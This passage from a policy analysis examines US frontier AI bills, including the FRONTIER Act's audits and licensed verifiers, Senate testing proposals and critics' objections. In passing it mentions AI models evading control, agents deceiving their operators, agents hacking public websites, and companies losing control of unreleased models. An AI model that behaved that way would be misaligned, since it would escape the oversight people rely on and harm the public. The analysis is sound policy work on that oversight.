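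Obernolte has also proposed going beyond a voluntary center. On 23 July, four weeks after the committee vote, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that would subject the largest developers to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

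## Licensing private verifiers under a government office

The FRONTIER Act divides the work differently from the bills to put CAISI into law. The government would set the goal and license private organisations to check whether companies meet it, and the companies would hire these organisations themselves. Supporters doubt that a public agency could keep up with the technology well enough to check frameworks itself.

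### Regulatory markets and Fathom's proposals

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set objectives and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of meeting them. Daniel King recounts the proposal in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A law built this way would not have to name particular tests, so Congress would not have to amend it when the tests go out of date. King expects the market to attract former engineers from the big AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government AI institutes.

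Competition could also favour lenient verifiers. King argues that no developer will want a verifier that charges more or is known to be slow or incompetent. But developers might equally avoid one known for finding problems. King's answer is that a verifier would lose its licence for biased or shoddy work, so the scheme depends heavily on how well the licensing office can judge verifiers.

Fathom, a nonprofit, developed a similar idea into the independent verification organization, or IVO. Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary system in which a state or federal government sets safety goals and authorises a marketplace of expert bodies, independent of both industry and government. By June 2026 Fathom wanted to make part of the system compulsory. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the stakes are too high for voluntary participation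 where the danger is catastrophic, as with cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. For ordinary harms to people and property, companies could still choose to join, in return for market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance.

Fathom also wants IVOs to test the models directly, not just confirm that developers do what they say. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

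### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have written CAISI into law and put it in charge of licensing IVOs, and CAISI's director would also have analysed their reports. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against its limits on state law.

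Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with two cosponsors from each party. The main changes are these:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Size tests for developers | Revenue in the previous year | Revenue and AI spending over three years, with no minimum for the lowest tier |
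| Reviews | One combined audit and assessment | An annual audit, and a separate assessment at least every six months |
| Response to imminent danger | The verifier notifies attorneys general, who can go to court | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Limits on state law | Laws on model development, for three years | Three subjects, with no end date |
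| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. King thinks the center could still develop measurement methods for everyone to use, while other officials license and enforce. Under the June draft, CAISI would have both borrowed unrestricted models from companies by voluntary agreement and supervised the verifiers reporting on those companies. The FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9363 together would have the advantage of giving these jobs to different offices, but the new office would have to build from nothing the technical knowledge that CAISI already has.

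### Three sizes of developer

The bill applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duties grow with the company:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and must tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo an annual audit. The company has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months.
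- A very large developer must also retain an IVO. Here the amounts are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. This tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute.

Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", Ripon Advance reported. But a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue. Such a company would need neither a framework nor an audit, and if it kept its model in-house, it would have to give the government little more than incident reports.

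The Under Secretary could not close this gap, because the bill allows the thresholds only to be raised. King would let either test trigger the top tier. King would also let the computing threshold be lowered as well as raised, since better training methods may produce equally dangerous models with less computing power.

### The annual audit

A large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to report on whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor would not need a licence but would have to show competence, including experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither firm could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needed, but could restrict note-taking and require the auditor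 to work on the developer's premises. The auditor's report would have to describe any material deviations from the framework and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

Suppose the hypothetical developer is large enough to need an audit. The auditor would see in the access logs that an engineer used the model nine days before the promised test finished. The bill does not define "substantially" or specify when a deviation is material, so the auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer had substantially complied and might leave the engineer's early use out of the report.

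The developer's own duty is stricter because it must "comply with" its framework, not just "substantially" comply. Each day of a violation can cost it up to $1 million, so the nine days could cost it up to $9 million, but only if the Attorney General found out. The Attorney General would be entitled to a redacted copy of the audit, while the Under Secretary appears to get the full text.

All this assumes that the logs exist. The bill requires developers to keep audit reports and any redacted material, but it does not expressly require them to record safety decisions as they make them. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. The Under Secretary could probably require such records in the rules on minimum requirements for frameworks. The same rules could exclude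 promises too vague to check.

The 27% test result would probably pass the audit without comment, because the developer's framework has no rule about statistical uncertainty. The developer would have to publish the result in a report when it released the model, and the bill prohibits knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements in that report, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But neither kind of review expressly covers whether a threshold determination was right. An IVO could examine the determination when it assesses how the developer monitors risk, but a company below the top tier doesn't need an IVO.

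### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Its work would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance that is not publicly available, serious harmful conduct by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

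The most natural way to apply this is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose the invented developer's model brings $20 billion a year in benefits, and the catastrophe is an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. If the epidemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model passes, but at 1 in 200 the expected loss rises to $50 billion and the model fails.

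The IVO could not tell these two cases apart using the novice test, which measures only how many people completed one laboratory task. It would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would manage the remaining steps, and how many victims would die. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five, which is the difference between passing and failing here. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have clinical trials that measure both.

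The standard would be troubling even if the estimates were perfect. If the same model brought $200 billion a year in benefits, it would meet the standard even with almost a 1 in 50 chance each year of killing a million people. Because the standard compares total benefits with total risk, a developer whose benefits already outweighed the risk could also refuse a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk and still comply. The bill also does not state whether to count all of a new model's benefits or only the improvement over the model it replaces.

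An IVO could not apply the definition directly, so it would use substitutes, such as a maximum success rate for novices or a minimum standard for filters. The Under Secretary could prescribe some of these in the rules on assessments and leave the rest to each IVO. Fathom praised the bill for setting "one public standard", but two IVOs with different assumptions could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

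### Granting and revoking a licence

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would update them, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer carried it out, and who would do the work. It could subcontract specialised parts but would remain responsible for them. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written. The Under Secretary would also have to find that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. No applicant could meet this second requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend changes but cannot make a developer adopt them, so the Under Secretary would presumably have to read it loosely.

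The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that has submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or failed in its legal duties, or whose methods have become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it can show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was at fault for not carrying it out. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations, making the important ones harder to identify.

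Fathom favours the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". But experience in the field provides very little evidence about catastrophic risk. If an IVO approved a model with a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance that none had happened after ten years. The office would have to find bad verifiers by examining their work, for instance by having a second IVO repeat an assessment. Because the bill shields licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes, the threat of losing their licence would have to be their main incentive to be careful.

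The small size of the market is another problem. If five companies each received two reports a year, IVOs would write only ten regular reports in total. An IVO that lost one client might lose a large part of its income. Fathom itself says that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification more naturally than mandatory verification. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether the market is working and whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

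### One assessment cycle

Each IVO would decide how often to report, but at least once every six months. Suppose the invented developer is now in the top tier and its IVO finishes a report on 1 March 2029. The deadlines would be:

- **1 March:** The IVO sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It finds the 30% threshold too lenient and recommends 10%.
- **15 March:** The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do. It offers to lower the threshold to 20%, starting with its next model.
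- **22 March:** The IVO has seven days from the developer's reply to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. It concludes that 20% is not.
- **31 March:** By day 30, the developer files its own report with the Under Secretary, including its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment by this date.
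- **1 September:** The next assessment is due.

The Under Secretary has had the full report since 1 March, so the developer cannot make the findings look less serious to the government. The 30-day filing must also summarise the IVO's view of whether the developer followed its framework, although the bill does not list such a finding among the contents of an assessment report. The requirement may be left over from the June draft, which combined the two reviews.

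By 31 March the developer has met every deadline, but the threshold for its current model is still 30%. The bill requires the developer to respond to the recommendation but not to adopt it, and imposes no general duty to achieve acceptable mitigation. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, but the bill sets no explicit penalty for breaking them. The published opinion would embarrass the developer and might be enough to make it adopt the recommendation. The main change Fathom requests would address this gap by giving the government more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

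### Between reports and in an emergency

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to recheck an earlier finding, check whether the developer had made a fix, or look into a significant change such as a safety incident. An IVO must also send a supplemental report, without being asked, within seven days if new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The developer then has seven days to reply, the IVO has seven more to give its opinion, and the developer must file with the Under Secretary by day 21.

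If an IVO concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary must normally first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can request a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. No other federal official, including the president, could use another route to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

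The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this could include a present risk of a disaster that is years away, but a court might well interpret "imminent" closer to its ordinary meaning.

The power to act also covers more developers than the warning system does. The Secretary can issue an order against any frontier developer, but the duty to refer applies only to IVOs, and only top-tier developers must have an IVO. *Congress moves at tech pace* also points out that the Secretary doesn't have to act on a report, and that the bill doesn't let the government subpoena information to investigate incidents. The objection about subpoenas is weaker for the top tier, where the Under Secretary can order new assessments and see the unredacted reports and supporting material.

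### Penalties and state law

Most violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. Violating an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can mean up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General and any state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports can sue, but only the federal government can enforce an emergency order. The penalties for the IVO system omit the duty to show the government an unredacted assessment and include a subsection under which developers have no duties, which looks like a numbering error. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to hand over the assessment.

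States would lose some powers in return for federal oversight. The June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would block a narrower set of state laws, only those on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but with no end date. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

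The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it is unclear whether this covers laws that states have already passed. King describes it as a limit on new state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says it targets closely related state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If the sponsors' summary is right, states could lose the power to enforce those laws as soon as the bill passed, while the federal duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit would start a year later.

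*Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that the bill's limits on states might survive if a court struck down the federal duties, because nothing in the bill ties the two together. Adding one sentence to the bill could prevent this.

### Writing the rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill becoming law to issue three sets of rules, covering minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing and supervision of IVOs, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. All three would have to go through public notice and comment. If the office allowed 60 days for comments and 45 to consider them, it would have 75 days to hire staff and draft the rules. The bill sets no deadline for appointing the Under Secretary, so the office might have even less time.

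The office could probably finish the rules on frameworks by the deadline, because the bill already lists what a framework must cover. The criteria for significant changes also look manageable. The licensing rules are much harder to write, since they must cover conflicts of interest, applications, expert panels, minimum requirements for assessments, corrective action and the handling of secret material. The office could meet the deadline by writing rules with little detail and leaving the methods to applicants, but it would then face the hard scientific questions when deciding whether an applicant's plan was good enough.

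A delay would affect the two reviews differently. Developers would have to publish frameworks and undergo audits a year after the bill became law, even if the Under Secretary had not finished the minimum requirements. But the duty to retain an IVO starts only a year after the office licenses the first one with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for that licence, so existing very large developers would never need an IVO if the office never granted one. If the office issued its rules on time and took six months to grant the first licence, these developers would not need an IVO until about two years after the bill became law.

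### Support and status

King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock had called the draft "net-negative as written". CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

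The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it appears not to have moved since. Even among the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Like H.R. 9363, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if this Congress ends without passing it.

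## Government standards, mandatory testing and the power to block a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers write their own safety frameworks, although the government could set minimum requirements. Some critics think that checking companies against their own rules is too weak, and that a government check could make bad rules look respectable.

Suppose the invented developer has a rival, under whose framework a model counts as dangerous if more than 10% of novices complete the same laboratory task with its help. The rival's model scores 12%, and the rival releases it anyway with ordinary safeguards. The invented developer's model scores 27% against its own threshold of 30%, and this time its logs show no lapses. A verifier that checks only adherence would pass the invented developer and fail the rival, even though the rival's model helps far fewer people. Anyone who saw only the verdicts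 would trust the wrong company, and the rival would have a reason to raise its threshold to 30%.

A verifier could reduce this problem by publishing each company's threshold next to the verdict. That would help readers who look at the details, but it would not help if a law rewarded every company that passed, whatever it had promised. Yet if nobody checked adherence, the public might never learn that the rival had broken its stricter promise. The critics would have the government set the same threshold for both companies.

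### The letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate's party leaders to demand that any AI law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. The signatories included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Some, including ARI, had supported a voluntary institute two years earlier.

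The signatories cited incidents that summer involving groups of AI agents, as well as whistleblowers at the companies. They accused companies of releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for federal rules that would let states set stricter ones.

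One of their complaints was that outsiders can't tell whether companies follow "even their own commitments". That is a reason to check adherence, which a verifier could do without any government standard. The case for government standards depends on the further claim that companies left to themselves will set their standards too low. The letter supports this with a general appeal to experience of tech companies, without discussing any particular framework. The claim is still plausible, since a strict threshold can delay a product and a lenient one does the company little harm.

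The signatories left Congress to determine the content of the standards, choose the agency, and decide whether it could block a release. The schemes below differ on these points.

### The 2024 Act

The most detailed proposal is U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Its sponsors introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and authorised a $50 million budget for it. The US AI Safety Institute would have provided only advice and technical help.

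The office would have had a year to design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would also have written a rubric for judging whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The process for a new model would have gone like this:

1. A developer planning to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations runs the office's test and submits the results.
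2. The head of the office, an Under Secretary, may open a review, which can last up to 90 days. The Under Secretary can demand any further material the review needs.
3. If the risks are not sufficiently mitigated, the Under Secretary may prohibit the release, with an explanation.
4. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each step can take another 90 days.

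Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could have led to up to ten years in prison, and other violations could have brought a fine of up to $1 million a day.

The bill banned the release of models that the Under Secretary had already prohibited, but did not expressly ban release during a review. A developer might have given notice and released the model the next day. The Secretary could have closed this gap with regulations on timing. Without them, a prohibition could have come too late for an open model, because people who have downloaded a copy can keep it.

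The bill also covered only release outside the company, so it would not have applied to the hypothetical developer's promise to test a model before any employee uses it. Nor would it have applied to any threshold the developer set for losing control of a model, because the office could not require tests for that kind of risk.

### The schemes of 2025 and 2026

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents hacked into public websites and systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

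In October, Senator Cantwell proposed a framework that went further than the voluntary bill she co-sponsored in February. NIST would write "measurable, risk-based standards" for catastrophic risks, including loss of human control and AI systems that improve themselves. Developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

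Under Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework, government and outside experts would share the testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that a committee aide suggested testing for biological and nuclear weapons risks might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators. The framework has no legislative text. The aide said penalties might be civil or criminal but the details would have to come later, so it's unclear who would stop a company that released a model without passing its audit.

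In separate talks, Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty of care, a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of a model it deemed unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, which the coalition asked the Senate not to do.

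These terms come from anonymous aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed source. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges", without saying who they would be.

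In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a licensed private body, would have to test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only because of these risks, with protections against political favouritism.

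In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Two, risk assessments and outside testing, largely continue the June plan. The others would place evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and let government control the pace of development, including by blocking risky training. Under the proposed limit, a much stronger model could not help build its successor until 60 to 90 days had passed. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) points out that the wait Anthropic has adopted for itself is only 14 days.

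The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is some evidence for the coalition's argument. Even a company that publicly favours a long wait has chosen a much shorter one while its competitors don't have to wait at all.

The four schemes with the most detail on these questions compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who tests | What triggers a test | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
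| 2024 Act | A new Commerce Department office | The developer, using the office's test | A planned release, above 10²⁶ operations | The Under Secretary |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and outside experts | A planned release, then continuous testing | No release without an audit; enforcer undecided |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Congress, through a general duty of care | Disputed | Undecided; covers only the most advanced models | The federal government, subject to the courts |
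| Amodei's proposals | Congress names the risks; the author of the detailed standards is open | A government agency or licensed private bodies | Computing power above a threshold | The federal government |

### What becomes of the developer's framework

The 2024 Act did not mention safety frameworks. A developer could have kept one for its own use, but the office would have judged the model by the government's test and rubric. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would also make its own assessments, so it might use a framework mainly to learn what the company was worried about.

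Under a duty of care, a developer's safety framework becomes evidence of whether it has acted reasonably. The negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The hypothetical developer would presumably submit its framework and test results. The secretary could reply that 30% is an unreasonable threshold and cite the rival's 10%. This gives companies a reason not to have the weakest framework in the industry. But the rival has also given the government a document showing that it released a model that counted as dangerous under its own rules, so developers could still benefit from making modest promises.

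Cantwell's auditors would compare a model with NIST's standards, so the developer's own thresholds would be mostly irrelevant to whether it could release the model. The framework could still help a company meet its duty to disclose risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposal, gives the framework a larger role. Developers would have to publish a framework and regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator.

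None of these schemes clearly requires developers to get government approval for their frameworks. The closest is an August 2026 blueprint, ARI (2026), which would hold every covered developer's published framework to federal minimum standards that define adequacy. Independent reviewers would then verify compliance. If the federal maximum were 15%, the invented developer would have to rewrite its framework, while the rival could keep its 10% limit and would still have to answer for breaking it.

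### Can government define and measure a standard?

A binding standard would remove the advantage of writing a weak promise. It could also settle questions a company has left open, such as what to do with an uncertain result. But somebody has to define what counts as too dangerous and find a test that measures it.

The 2024 Act would have made the office start from a baseline of what people could do without a frontier model. This is better than the invented developer's flat 30%, which has no baseline. Suppose the office decides that a model may raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The developer tests two groups of 134 novices. In the group with the model, 36 succeed (27%), compared with 27 (20%) in the group with only a web search. The measured increase is 7 points, but the 95% confidence interval is from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 17.

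The office could require developers to show that the whole interval is below 10 points. If the measured rates stayed the same, that would take about 1,500 people in each group, which would be expensive but possible. Every developer would face the same rule. A government standard would therefore improve on the private one, even though the science is just as uncertain.

The bill defined the baseline as what a person can do without a *covered* model, so help from smaller models would count towards it. As those models improved, the baseline would rise, and a frontier model could give more dangerous help in total without failing the test.

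Government is probably best placed to set standards for weapons, because it has secret knowledge about real attacks that companies lack. It is already trying something similar for cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a June 2026 executive order that has national security officials build a classified benchmark and decide which models meet a classified threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to its first trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency has authority to set the standards and make the final decision on a model. Secrecy makes the test harder to game, but outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it fairly.

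It is much less clear what the standard would be for loss of control and automated research. METR could not establish whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for automated research, even with the company's internal data, and a federal agency using the same definition would have had the same difficulty. The agency could have chosen a clearer definition, such as a numerical threshold, but a number may be a poor measure of the danger.

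Amodei says Anthropic favoured transparency laws at first because of this kind of uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, citing recent models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. That is a good argument for a cyber standard but a weaker one for a standard on loss of control, which he described in June as a danger that "may not be far behind".

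Supporters of government standards can reply that a rule need not measure danger directly. For example, a verifier could check most of Amodei's waiting period from dates and access logs, much as it would check whether an engineer used a model too early. Congress would still have to define a "much stronger" model and decide what counts as helping to build the next one, but those are easier questions than how likely the model is to escape control. Security rules can work similarly. RAND, a research organisation, has studied how AI developers could protect their systems, using cases from the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where compliance regimes already enforce security standards.

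Critics can also point out that companies will lobby the agency to weaken a government standard, just as they might weaken their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself. A standard based on the leading company's practices could be easy for that company to meet and expensive for everyone else. A public rule-making process would at least let competitors and critics object, which they can't do when a company edits its own framework.

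A federal standard could also discourage companies from promising more than the law requires. If the standard allowed a threshold of 15%, a company that had set its own at 10% might raise it. The ARI blueprint would not prevent this, though a verifier could hold the company to its stricter promise until the threshold changed, and could report the change.

The order in which government acts also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a federal blueprint from OpenAI on this point, finding that its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on prerequisites OpenAI had not stated. If Congress required audits against a federal standard before the standard existed, auditors would have to use the companies' own frameworks or invent a standard themselves.

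The best arrangement is probably to set federal limits for the risks that government can measure and, for the rest, to check that developers follow their own safety frameworks. Government standards would still require verification. Under the 2024 Act, the developer would have run the government's test itself, so the office would still have needed to check whether the developer had tested the right version and reported every result.

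### Prospects in Congress

According to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill was the most likely vehicle for AI safety legislation in 2026, but the negotiators disagreed over how far it should go. The talks had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

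Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. This puts Cantwell in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where she could turn her framework into a bill. Democratic leaders have called for AI legislation but may get a cool response from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats would also need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest plan has so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

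## The case for voluntary commitments without a statutory mandate

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI czar, has criticised Anthropic's proposals throughout 2026. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In March he objected to "a permissioning regime in Washington", under which companies would need approval to release new models (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). By August he was accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, 2026). Sacks thinks developers are responsible for making sure their technology is safe. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

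Some critics of strict rules would accept a federal law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a review of Senator Cantwell's framework, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute says he thinks a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute" that replaces state rules. The White House's legislative proposal would also override state AI laws, and would create no new regulatory bodies, according to a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

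The opponents mostly argue against government approval of models. Some of their arguments apply much less to a law that only has the government check whether a developer has followed its own framework.

### Uncertain tests and legal findings

A fine or a prohibition needs a finding that will hold up in court, so two competent testers should usually reach the same answer. AI testing is often not that reliable. Neither the invented developer's 27% result nor METR's review of Anthropic established whether a model had crossed a threshold. If a penalty of $1 million a day had depended on that question, someone would have had to answer yes or no, and the company might have paid heavily over a result that reasonable people interpret differently.

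Amodei, who now wants binding rules, and the Institute for Security and Technology have raised similar worries. Sacks goes further and doubts the danger itself. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he compared AI to climate change, as a predicted catastrophe used to justify government intervention with "very little evidence to support it". But he also said he was open to evidence, and his description of Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon" implies that there is already evidence of at least one serious risk.

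The uncertainty of testing is a strong reason not to penalise a company over whether its model has crossed a threshold, and an even stronger reason not to certify that its safeguards are adequate. It is a weak reason to oppose checking whether the company followed its own framework, since that depends mostly on records. Someone whose only objection was the state of the science could support a law limited to those checks.

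### The advantage to large companies

Sacks often accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he repeated the accusation after Amodei published the November plan.

Much of the cost of an audit is the same whatever the size of the company. At $1 million, roughly the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderate audit, the bill would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 2% for one earning $50 million. The larger company also already has lawyers. The law would therefore hurt small competitors whatever its supporters' motives, and Sacks himself conceded in March that Anthropic's motives might be ideological.

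A fixed computing threshold could make the problem worse over time, because more companies can afford to cross it as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10 million in under seven years. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

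Congress could solve most of this with a size test like the one in the FRONTIER Act, though King noted that such a test can leave out some companies that spend heavily. An audit costing $1 million a year would add very little to the expenses of a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years.

Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down, Fortune reported. He thinks whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also worries about leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep companies from writing the law, but it doesn't show that there should be no law.

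### Compliance work and safety work

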